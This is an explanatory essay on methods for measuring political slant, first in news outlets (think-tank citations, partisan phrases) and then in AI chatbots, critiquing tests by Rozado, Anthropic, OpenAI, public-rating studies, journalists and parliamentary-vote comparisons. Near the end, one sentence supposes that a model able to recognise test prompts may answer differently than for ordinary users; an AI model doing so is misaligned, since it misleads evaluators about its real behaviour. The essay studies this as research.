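where *b*ⱼ reflects the group's ideology and *a*ⱼ its appeal for other reasons, such as a reputation for good research. An outlet gets the score of a hypothetical legislator who would cite the groups in the same proportions. With only two groups, the model reduces to

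ln(citations of first group / citations of second group) = *a* + *bx*

where *a* and *b* are now the differences between the two groups. Suppose the speeches in Congress give *a* = −2 and *b* = 0.04. An outlet that cites the first group twice as often as the second would then score (ln 2 + 2) / 0.04, or about 67.

Groseclose and Milyo estimated the centrist American voter's score at 50.1, and 18 of the 20 outlets were to the left of that. The New York Times scored 73.7 and Fox News' *Special Report* 39.7. The Wall Street Journal's news pages were the most liberal at 85.1, slightly above the average Democrat in Congress. They defended this surprising result by citing other evidence that the paper's reporting is far to the left of its editorials.

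The method assumes that journalists and legislators with the same politics cite the same groups equally often. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, gives several reasons to doubt this. Journalists may look for technical experts, while politicians look for allies. If more of the recognised experts work at liberal groups, the press will seem liberal. In the example, suppose expertise alone makes journalists cite the first group 65% more often, relative to the second, than legislators with the same politics would. This adds 0.5 to *a* for journalists, and the method would still give the outlet a score of 67, although its politics would correspond to a score of about 55.

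Groseclose and Milyo anticipated the objection and added three measures of how scholarly each group was. Adding them shifted the average outlet's score by less than three points. Nyhan replies that these measures, which include job titles such as "fellow", put the RAND Corporation in the same category as the Family Research Council, a conservative advocacy group.

Groups also differ in whom they lobby. The National Taxpayers Union, which wants lower taxes, received 566 citations in Congress, more than any other group in the published list, but only 63 in the media. According to VoxEU's *Fair and balanced after all*, the political scientist John Gasper found that the liberal bias essentially disappears without this group. A single politician can also distort a group's position. The American Civil Liberties Union came out slightly right of centre because conservatives liked to quote its opposition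 to a campaign finance bill. The Republican senator Mitch McConnell alone supplied more than an eighth of its citations in Congress.

The location of the centre is a separate assumption. Groseclose and Milyo inferred the average voter's position from votes in Congress, after correcting for things like the overrepresentation of small states. Puglisi and Snyder instead compared newspapers' endorsements on state ballot measures with how citizens voted, and found that the average newspaper's position almost exactly matched that of its state's median voter. Endorsements come from editorial pages, but they also found that news and editorial sections had nearly the same partisan position. In *Measuring media* (2007), Gelman was more impressed by Groseclose and Milyo's think-tank study than Nyhan was, but agreed that "bias" was not quite the right word, because it implies a deviation from an unbiased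 position that the study doesn't measure.

### From citations to phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro, whose counts of "death tax" and "estate tax" supplied the first example of a vocabulary score, let the data choose what to count. Gelman (2011), in *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias*, calls their method a generalisation of the earlier one. For every two- or three-word phrase in the 2005 *Congressional Record*, the official transcript of Congress, Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated

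(*rD* − *dR*)² / [(*r* + *d*)(*r* + *R*)(*d* + *D*)(*R* + *D*)]

where *r* and *d* are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and *R* and *D* are their uses of all other phrases of the same length. A simple ratio of *r* to *d* would favour phrases that one Republican happened to say once and no Democrat ever said. This statistic favours phrases that one party uses both often and disproportionately. After removing phrases that were too rare or too common in newspapers, the researchers kept the 1,000 most partisan.

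They then fitted a straight line for each phrase, relating its frequency in a legislator's speeches to the share of the 2004 presidential vote that George W. Bush won in the legislator's district or state. If *a* is the line's intercept, *b* its slope and *f* the phrase's frequency in a newspaper, the newspaper's score is

Σ *b*(*f* − *a*) / Σ *b*²

summed over all the phrases. The result is an estimate of how Republican a legislator's district would be if that legislator talked like the newspaper.

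The method covered 433 newspapers, far more than research assistants could have coded by hand, but individual scores are imprecise. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, the estimates correlated at 0.61 with the real vote shares. They infer that about 63% of the variation between newspapers is probably noise. The scores also correlated at 0.40 with ratings by users of a media directory, though most newspapers in the directory had only a few ratings.

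The Chicago Defender, a historically Black newspaper, was left out because its measured slant was more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely because it often used the phrase "African American". Democrats in Congress use that phrase more than Republicans do, but a newspaper written for Black readers would need it whatever its politics. The exclusion removed the most obvious case of a phrase that tracked subject matter instead of slant, but smaller cases could remain in the data unnoticed.

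The tax phrases show how this can shift the zero point. In 2005, The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", and the conservative Washington Times used "estate tax" 1.3 times as often. On the two-phrase scale from the opening example, where the Democrats' average is −1 and the Republicans' is +1, the Post scores −1.23 and the Times −0.23. The scale orders the papers correctly but puts the conservative one on the Democratic side, probably because "estate tax" is also the tax's legal name, which reporters use by default. Gentzkow and Shapiro avoid this error by comparing newspapers only with one another.

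Nyhan considers phrases a better starting point than think tanks, but the two methods do not clearly support each other. Their scores have a correlation of 0.36 across the six outlets that both studies scored. With so few outlets, dropping just one can change whether the methods appear to agree. The correlation rises to 0.94 without The Wall Street Journal and falls to −0.90 without The Washington Times.

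### Applying the method to chatbots

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, adapted the phrase method to 28 language models: 20 conversational models, six base models and two that he had deliberately given a political slant. All are now outdated. (A base model has learned to continue text from the web but has had no further training to follow instructions.) The procedure has five steps:

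1. Take the remarks in the *Congressional Record* from 2010 to 2022 and remove very common words and congressional jargon.
2. Rank the two-word phrases by Gentzkow and Shapiro's statistic.
3. Drop phrases that are rare in a sample of New York Times articles, along with the 100 most common ones, and keep the 1,000 most partisan phrases for each party.
4. Have each model write 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures.
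5. Count the 2,000 phrases in the model's output and compare their distribution with each party's.

The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If *p* and *q* are a phrase's shares in the two distributions and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, the standard formula is

JSD = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*)

It is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, or about 0.69, for distributions with no phrases in common. The slant score is

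JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

so a negative number means that the model's phrases are closer to the Democrats'.

All 20 conversational models scored on the Democratic side. The base models did too, but by much less. Of the two deliberately slanted models, LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases, while RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones.

### When ordinary English resembles one party

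The result for RightwingGPT gives reason to doubt that a score of zero means no slant. Rozado suggests two explanations: LeftwingGPT may be more extreme than RightwingGPT, or Republicans in Congress may use phrases that are less common in everyday language. The Democratic list includes "health insurance" and "domestic violence", while the Republican list includes "fiscal year" and "marine corps". Rozado calls the second explanation speculative, but a small example shows how large the effect could be.

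Suppose there are only two phrases. Democrats use them in proportions of 0.8 and 0.2, and Republicans in proportions of 0.2 and 0.8. In a plain reference text that takes no side, the proportions are 0.7 and 0.3 because the first phrase is more common in ordinary English. The average of the text's proportions and the Democrats' is 0.75 and 0.25, so the divergence between them is

½ [0.8 ln(0.8/0.75) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25)] + ½ [0.7 ln(0.7/0.75) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25)] ≈ 0.007

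The same calculation for the Republicans gives 0.133. The table also includes two chatbots that use the second phrase more often than it appears in the plain text.

| Text | Shares of the two phrases | Divergence from Democrats | Divergence from Republicans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.133 | −0.126 |
| Chatbot A | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.086 | −0.062 |
| Chatbot B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0 |

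The plain text scores as strongly Democratic. Chatbot A also scores as Democratic, although it favours the Republicans' phrase more than ordinary English does. Chatbot B scores zero but is the furthest from ordinary usage. Treating zero as neutral would therefore rank the three texts by bias in exactly the reverse order.

The most direct way to test whether Rozado's real phrase lists have this problem would be to have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans answer the same prompts as the models, then score their answers. If the two groups' average were well below zero, it would be a better neutral point than zero. A cheaper test would score large collections of everyday writing, such as letters or recorded conversations, though these would cover different subjects. A researcher could also restrict the lists to pairs of phrases for the same thing, such as "estate tax" and "death tax". This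 would remove most differences of topic. However, one phrase in a pair can still be the ordinary term, as the Washington Times example shows.

The base models learned from a broad sample of web text, so their mild Democratic score could be roughly what ordinary writing gets. If so, everyday English would explain their score but not the gap between them and the conversational models. This comparison is rough because base models often produce incoherent text and conversational models write in a more polished, explanatory style.

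The prompts may also affect the score. "Voting rights" was one of the 27 topics, and Rozado also lists it as a phrase typical of Democrats. A model asked for recommendations on voting rights will almost inevitably use the phrase, whatever it recommends. Other topics, such as "Second Amendment rights", could push the score the other way, and the overall effect is unknown. Since every model got the same topics, this matters less for comparing models than for judging how far any of them is from neutral.

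The filter based on The New York Times could also affect which phrases make the list. It removes phrases that the newspaper rarely prints, and Ad Fontes Media and others rate the paper as left-leaning. If its journalists avoid some of the most pointed Republican phrases, blander ones such as "fiscal year" would take their place. Repeating the selection with a conservative newspaper, or with no newspaper, would show whether this matters.

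### What a million news articles can validate

Rozado tested the method on a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. He grouped the articles by outlet and year, calculated the same score for each group, and compared it with the outlet's AllSides label. The correlation was 0.80. He says this confirms that partisan phrases are a valid proxy for political bias in a body of text.

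This is good evidence that the phrases can order news outlets. Outlets that AllSides places further to the right use more of the Republicans' phrases, and the correlation of 0.80 means that the labels account for 64% of the variation in the scores. That correlation is twice the one Gentzkow and Shapiro found with readers' ratings. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of outlets, since a sample that runs from "Left" to "Right" is easier to sort than one of local newspapers. The result also depends on only 48 news organisations, because splitting each outlet into years adds data points but not outlets.

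The two measures may not be fully independent either. On a page about Groseclose's research, AllSides says it considers his findings along with other evidence. The page cites the 2005 paper, but its figures don't match. It scores The Wall Street Journal's news pages at 55.1 instead of 85.1, and it includes the Detroit Free Press, which the paper didn't score. According to Nyhan, Groseclose later converted Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase scores to his own scale, which may be the source of these figures. If so, Rozado checked a phrase method against ratings that an earlier phrase method had influenced. The influence is probably small, because AllSides also uses many other methods.

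Like any correlation, this one can't validate the zero point. In the news data, the average score of the outlets that AllSides labels "Center" could have served as an alternative neutral point. A chatbot to the right of those outlets would be hard to describe as left-leaning on this measure, even with a negative score. But using that average would make the result depend on AllSides' idea of the centre, which the vocabulary method was supposed to avoid.

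The method also may not work as well on chatbots as on news. News outlets choose their subjects, and part of the correlation probably comes from those choices. An outlet that runs a story about the southern border every day will use "southern border" often, and its interest in the subject may well reflect its politics. In Rozado's experiment, the researcher chose the subjects, so the phrases can only measure how a model discusses a subject it was given. We can't tell from the news articles how well they measure that. A better validation would have a politically balanced group of readers rate chatbot answers to a fixed set of prompts, without knowing which model wrote them, and compare the ratings with the phrase scores.

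### Separating slant from topic, style and length

In practice, slant is mixed with everything else in an embedding, but Li and colleagues' formula for the distance between two embeddings assumed that they were cleanly separate. Whether researchers use embeddings or phrase counts, they can't tell from the data which part of a similarity comes from slant and which from topic, style or length unless they add some assumption or intervention.

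A score that correlates strongly with human labels may still largely reflect topic. Li and colleagues built a score for gratitude in online comments that identified grateful comments very well. Yet features meant to capture topic explained 78% of the variation in the score, while length and punctuation explained only 2%. Topic and gratitude are hard to separate here because the topic features came from the words in the comments, and "thanks" is both a topic feature and an expression of gratitude. "Gun violence" is similarly ambiguous because it names a subject and is also one side's preferred way of describing it.

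Their proposed remedy is to compare each text with a neutralised version of itself. A language model rewrites the text to remove the thing being measured while keeping the topic and everything else the same. The score is then

score of the original − score of the neutralised version

In the two-phrase example, if the neutralised version of Chatbot A's answer used the phrases in the same proportions as the plain text, the result would be −0.062 − (−0.126) = +0.064. The chatbot would now score slightly Republican, which matches how it uses the two phrases.

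Li and colleagues haven't tested this remedy on political slant. Their only worked example, on gratitude, checks the score's stability and its overlap with topic, but not the rewriting. Rewriting for slant would bring its own problems. The rewriting model has to decide whether "estate tax" or "death tax" is the neutral term, so its own idea of neutrality becomes the zero point. Keeping the topic the same could also hide real slant. If an answer about crime discusses gun violence at length and never mentions repeat offenders, a faithful rewrite would keep that imbalance, and the subtraction would cancel it out. Researchers could check for the first problem by having several models, or writers from both parties, produce the neutralised versions. If the scores changed with the rewriter, the method would not have removed the dispute about where the centre is.

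### Four measures in one ranking

Rozado doesn't rely on vocabulary alone. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that first published Rozado's report, presents a ranking that combines four measures:

- the similarity of the model's phrases to each party's speeches;
- the politics of its policy recommendations, which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled left-leaning (−1), centrist (0) or right-leaning (+1);
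- its sentiment towards the 290 public figures, which GPT-4o-mini labelled negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1);
- its average results on three quizzes, including the Political Compass, each taken ten times.

The conversational models leaned left on all four measures. They recommended mostly left-leaning policies and wrote more positively about left-of-centre figures. This agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of the phrase lists explains the whole result. But the measures overlap, because GPT-4o-mini labelled both the recommendations and the comments, and the phrase counts use those same texts. If GPT-4o-mini tended to label mainstream policy proposals as left-leaning, or criticism of Republicans as neutral, more than one measure could be off in the same direction.

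To combine the measures, Rozado converted each one to *z*-scores,

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *x* is the model's result, *μ* the average across models and *σ* the standard deviation. He then took the plain average of the four, so each has a weight of 25%. The conversion puts different units on a common scale, but it gives a noisy measure as much weight as a precise one. It also discards the zero point. A *z*-score of 0 means that a model is average for the group, not that it is neutral.

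Rozado ranks the models from Google's Gemma 1.1 2B, which he calls the least biased conversational model, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the most biased. This order makes sense only if neutrality lies to the right of all 20 models. If ordinary English or a strict judge has shifted all the scores to the left, the neutral point could lie among the models, and one ranked among the least biased could be further from neutral than one in the middle of the list.

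Noise may also have improved some models' rankings. In the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, smaller models always rank as less biased than larger ones, and the two Gemma models are 15 places apart. Small models that respond less consistently to the prompts could end up nearer the centre without being more even-handed, as Debevc and colleagues found with the Political Compass. The size pattern doesn't hold for Anthropic's Claude 3 models, where Opus ranks as less biased than the smaller Haiku. Rozado acknowledges that a different mixture of measures might produce a different ranking.

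## Do methods without outlet ratings avoid the problem?

Methods without outlet ratings avoid only part of the problem. Several tests score a chatbot's answers without looking up outlets or counting phrases, so inherited labels and unrated websites don't distort the result. But each test still relies on another AI model, the public, journalists, experts or a parliament to decide which answers are neutral, and the choice matters. OpenAI's models come out as the most slanted in some of these tests and as mostly neutral in another.

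### AI models as graders

In Anthropic's November 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models, including itself. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics, asking for everything from persuasive essays to funny stories. The grader judged whether the two answers to each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%), xAI's Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%) scored highest for even-handedness, and Anthropic considers these four about equal. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%. The order changes on a second measure, how often answers acknowledge opposing views. Opus 4.1 led with 46%, and Llama 4 came fourth with 31%, ahead of Gemini and GPT-5.

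An even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favours. Llama's 66% could mean that it wrote better essays for the left, for the right, or for the left in some cases and the right in others. The score also defines neutrality as equal treatment of the two requests, which makes sense only if both are equally reasonable. Where the evidence strongly favours one side, a model that reports it accurately will give that side a better-supported answer and score lower as a result.

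Anthropic also checked its grader against others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. Agreement would be high even by chance, because most pairs pass. The six models' average score is 89.5%, and two graders who each passed 89.5% of pairs at random would agree on about 81% of them.

Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people. That is evidence that the models are reliable, but not that they are better judges. Two people may disagree about a pair because they have different politics, and a grader that always gives the same verdict on it hides that disagreement.

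Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5 and Claude graded pairs of answers using the same instructions. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people had different views. Claude failed such pairs for not engaging with the request. The two models differed on whether a polite non-answer counts as fair treatment.

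Andy Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies shouldn't grade themselves, partly because a model may be unable to detect its own bias and the public won't trust the result. He adds that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed in the way the test rewards. Claude answered with a system prompt (standing instructions) that asked for this behaviour, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. But Claude gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher marks than itself, so it didn't simply favour its own answers. Anthropic reported the same measures again for Claude Opus 4.5, and it has published its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test.

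OpenAI's evaluation, published a month before Anthropic's, covers only OpenAI's own models. The company wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking then graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It penalised one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals, as well as the faults described earlier. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero, so an answer can meet the company's own standard without getting a perfect score.

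Strongly worded liberal questions pushed the models further from objectivity than strongly worded conservative ones. That result depends on the two sets being equally provocative, which is hard to establish. Even in a milder pair, each question contains a claim that the other side would reject. The liberal question asks why conservatives are "opposed to immigrants", and the conservative one asks about the costs of an "open US border".

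OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that this figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If, hypothetically, one response in 1,000 were political, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 10% of political responses.

### The public as judge

Hall and two colleagues replaced the AI grader with ordinary Americans. Their study works much like AllSides' blind surveys, but with chatbots in place of news outlets. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements by comparing answers from 24 models on 30 political topics side by side, without knowing which model had written each answer.

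Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. On average, the perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies tested, and Democrats saw a weaker left slant in those of seven.

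A reader's own politics affects such ratings, because people tend to judge a text by its distance from what they consider the centre. Suppose Democrats put the centre at −0.5 and Republicans put it at +0.5 (invented figures). The table shows how they would rate two answers.

| Answer's position | Democrats' rating | Republicans' rating | Average, equal numbers | Average, 80% Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
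| −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

The first answer is between the two parties' centres, so whether it counts as left or right depends on who is in the sample. The second is left of both centres, so it counts as left in any mixture of the two groups. Agreement between the parties therefore makes a score's direction much more reliable, although its size still depends on the sample.

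Some verdicts depend on the mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents among the raters. In a later run of the study, with models released by late summer 2025, Grok had replaced OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, all the major models except Gemini leaned noticeably left on average, but Democrats saw a left slant in only three of five. At least one model was therefore rated left-leaning because of the Republicans and independents.

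Even full agreement between the parties wouldn't show that an answer was unfair. For example, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty, and people rated the answer as left-leaning. They may have objected to what it left out, such as the views of victims' families, or recognised a position that Democrats hold more often. The study mostly avoids the separate problem of accurate answers that seem biased, because its topics involve conflicts of values. Hall told Harrison that what people see as neutral may not be factually correct.

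Perceived slant may also reflect style. In the study, models instructed to be neutral gave answers that people rated as less slanted, and that used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often. A model could learn to sound balanced without changing which arguments it presents. Researchers could test whether style affects ratings by showing people two versions of an answer with the same arguments but different amounts of hedging.

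Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. Hall takes this as a sign that people want neutral AI. But the same people rated both quality and slant, and someone who likes an answer may be less inclined to call it slanted.

### Journalists and a 30-word limit

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested six models and labelled each answer by whether it gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a model that the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These percentages are consistent with 30 questions per model, in which case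 one answer would move a score by more than three points.

The Post told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room to present a second side. An outside replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, removed the restrictions step by step for two of the models.

| Test | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
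|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

With the Post's instructions, the replication got results close to the newspaper's (38.0% for Claude), so the changes in the table come from the set-up and not from different labelling. The instruction "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to matter because it frames the response as an essay, a form in which writers often argue for one side, but the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

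The last row of the table is the most debatable. The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excludes questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, where most Republicans would also say no. The Decoder notes that Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for expansion, which earned it credit for balance. Excluding such questions is reasonable, but it makes the selection of disagreements depend on opinion polls and on the threshold chosen.

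Mentioning both sides is also a weak standard of neutrality, because a model could give both sides' arguments every time and still always recommend the left-wing policy. The replication therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, regrade the remaining answers by stricter criteria. Although 15.8% of GPT-5.5's answers were left-only, 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left, 67.4% were at least slightly left of centre overall, and 10.5% were solidly left. For Claude, 29.5% showed some leftward preference. The share of GPT-5.5's answers that count as slanted is thus 11%, 16%, 67% or 73%, depending on the definition of slant.

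These stricter grades come from models made by the same two companies as the models they graded. The replication checked the judges against each other and a human reader, and agreement was generally high. But most of those checks concerned simpler labels, such as whether an answer mentions both sides, which is easier to judge than whether it leans slightly left.

### Experts, represented by AI judges

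The company Forum AI takes its standard from experts. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes an audit that put 3,136 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and scored the 12,542 answers for accuracy, neutrality and source quality. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported the audit on May 20. Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and others from both parties helped define a good answer. Forum AI then adjusted a set of AI judges until they matched the experts' consensus 86% of the time, and used those judges to score the answers.

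Almost a quarter of the answers failed on neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. These ratios don't show how often each chatbot failed, since 16 left-leaning failures and one right-leaning failure give the same ratio as 800 and 50.

An error rate of 14% could have a large effect on the neutrality figures. Suppose 14% of answers are really slanted and the judges misjudge 14% of answers of each kind. They would then fail

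0.86 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.24

or 24% of answers, close to the reported rate, and half of those failures would be mistakes. Random mistakes can't explain ChatGPT's ratio, however. If half its failures were mistakes that fell equally on both sides, the ratio could be no higher than three to one. To get 16 to one, the judges must be more accurate than that on ChatGPT's answers, or their mistakes must also lean left. A breakdown of the judges' disagreements with experts by political direction would help distinguish these possibilities.

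Forum AI acknowledges in *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* that where reasonable experts disagree, the judges may reflect "one defensible position among several". A bipartisan panel of former senior officials also represents both parties, but people who distrust the leadership of both might not accept it as neutral.

Whether a model passes a fairness test can depend on how the test defines fairness. ChatGPT agreed when given the claim that voter ID laws protect democracy, and agreed again when given the claim that they threaten it. Forum AI counts this as two failures. Anthropic's test might well pass the pair, because both users got equally helpful answers. A method that averages left and right scores would put ChatGPT in the centre.

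NewsBench also relies partly on outlet labels, because it checks whether chatbots cite state-controlled or commercial sources. About 15% of answers cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet, rising to 35% on foreign policy. Who controls an outlet is easier to establish than where it belongs on a left-right scale, as is also true of partisan sites that pose as local news. But the label doesn't show how an answer used the source. Claude, for example, cited a Chinese state newspaper on the American system of government, which is different from citing it for China's official position.

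The most widely quoted result, that 90% of answers about elections failed, combines all three measures, so it doesn't measure political slant. According to Bloomberg Law, nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. If neutrality failures were about as common on elections as in the whole audit, at least 29% of election answers failed only because of their sources.

Forum AI presents its work as independent of the AI companies, but it isn't independent of the Stanford study. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* identifies its author, Hall, as an adviser to the company. Agreement between the two projects is still informative, since one relied on the public and the other on experts, but it isn't independent confirmation.

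### Votes in parliament

Parliamentary records seem to remove the need for someone to judge political slant, because anyone can look up how a party voted. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and asked AI models to vote for or against what each motion proposed. For the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain. The models are small or old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, so the study is better evidence about the method than about current chatbots.

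In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. But agreement is a poor measure of ideology if a model tends to vote yes. If a model voted for every motion, its agreement with each party would equal the share of motions that party supported. Suppose an opposition party supported 70% and a governing party 40%. The model would seem much closer to the opposition, even though its votes reflected no political judgement.

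This is a realistic concern because a party's role affects its votes. Coalition members often oppose motions they might support in opposition, either because they promised their partners they would or because the motion criticises their own ministers. The Dutch motions date from 2022 to 2024, and the parties the models agreed with most, including the Socialists, the Party for the Animals and the combined Green and Labour party, were in opposition throughout. But so was the far-right Forum for Democracy, and the models agreed least with it and Geert Wilders's PVV. Being in opposition therefore can't explain the whole pattern. A cleaner comparison would use only parties in the same role, or free votes, in which parties don't tell their members how to vote.

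Chen and colleagues also placed the models on two scales from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties economically from left to right and culturally from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. They fitted a regression that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time, the regression recovered 81–97% of the variation in the experts' ratings. But they had at most 15 parties per country to fit it on, and accurate predictions for parties don't guarantee accurate ones for the models, which have no coalition partners or voters.

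The map makes the models look more centrist than the agreement figures do. On the Dutch map, the models score about 4 to 6 on an economic scale from 0 to 10, around the midpoint. On the cultural scale they score about 5 to 6, far from the progressive parties at 1 to 2 and closer to the Christian Democrats. Yet they agree most with parties on the left. Barmettler's Swiss study also got a more centrist result from a map than from agreement with parties. The map relies on experts as well as votes, whereas the agreement figures rely on votes alone.

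The study's most useful test doesn't depend on where the centre is. Chen and colleagues showed the models each motion again, this time naming a party as its author, and repeated this for every party in the parliament. For each party they calculated

(share of motions supported with the party's name − share supported without a name) × 100

In an invented example, if a model supported 60% of motions with no party named and 45% when they were attributed to Spain's far-right Vox, the result would be −15. Right-wing parties had the clearest negative results across most models, especially GPT-4o mini. The text of the motion stays the same, so neither its content nor the party's role in government can explain the change. The change may reflect prejudice, but a party's name can also suggest how it would carry out a vague proposal, and a human reader might reasonably take that into account.

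A newer Swedish study compares models with what parties say in a campaign rather than how they vote. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts, including arguments, opinion pieces and social media posts, that six models wrote on 107 issues. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral about a proposal, then compared it with the parties' positions before the 2026 election. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, and none clearly supported a single party. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

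Using campaign positions avoids the problem of coalition votes, but it still defines the centre by whichever parties are in parliament. A model that is centrist by Swedish standards could therefore be left-wing by American standards.

### When the prompt creates the slant

All these tests also need prompts, and the wording of a prompt can slant the answer before any referee rates it. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared two ways of writing prompts. The first, which some researchers use, is to fill a template such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" with a description of an issue. Chalkidis wrote 2,700 prompts this way and had Claude Opus 4.8 write another 2,700 from examples of real users' questions. Both sets covered the same six topics, three kinds of task and three user positions (neutral or on either side).

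Three models from Chinese, European and American developers then rated GPT 5.4 mini's answers from −2 to +2, where each end is one side of the issue. The table shows the average rating for neutral requests for information.

| Topic | Templates | Prompts written by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change (negative: more urgent action) | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Immigration (negative: more immigration) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
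| Russia and Ukraine (positive: pro-Ukraine) | +0.79 | +0.06 |

The model and the judges were the same, so the prompts must explain the differences. The neutral template for climate change mentions "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which Chalkidis thinks the model reads as asserting that the impact is severe rather than asking whether it is. The template for Ukraine refers to "the Russian invasion". Across 18 combinations of topic and task with a neutral user, answers to the templates averaged 0.48 points from neutral, compared with 0.07 for answers to the other prompts. Climate change and Ukraine account for 85% of the difference between the two methods, so the risk of using templates varies by subject.

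This doesn't prove that 0.07 is the true figure. Claude's prompts may have been unusually cautious, and Chalkidis didn't measure the model's slant with real users' questions because there were too few for most combinations. Some evidence suggests that Claude's prompts are a better substitute for those questions than the templates are. People who compared examples found Claude's prompts about as realistic as real users' questions, and found both more realistic than the templates. AI models distinguished the templates from the other prompts even more sharply than people did. If a model can recognise a test, it may answer differently than it would for an ordinary user, although the study didn't test whether this happened.

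Scores also depend on the task. When a user asked for a text arguing for urgent climate action, GPT 5.4 mini averaged −1.98, almost the end of the scale, with either kind of prompt. That score reflects the request more than the model's own leaning. Many of Anthropic's prompts are also requests for one-sided writing, and its method accounts for this by comparing how well the model fulfills requests to argue each side.

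Neutral questions can miss unequal treatment too. On immigration, GPT 5.4 mini was almost exactly neutral when a neutral user asked Claude's questions. It moved to −0.78 for users who favoured immigration but stayed at −0.04 for those who wanted to restrict it. Only a test that includes users from both sides would show that the model adapts to only one of them.

### Do the tests rank the companies alike?

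The tests rarely used the same versions of the models, and all of those versions now have successors. Any comparison is therefore more about companies than particular systems.

| Company | Perceived slant, May 2025 | Even-handedness, November 2025 | Neutrality failures, May 2026 | Left-only answers, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Least | 97% | 5 left for each right | 7% |
| Anthropic | Not reported | 94–95% | 13 left for each right | 43% |
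| xAI | Second most left | 96% | 4 right for each left | 40% |
| OpenAI | Most left | 89% | 16 left for each right | 80% |

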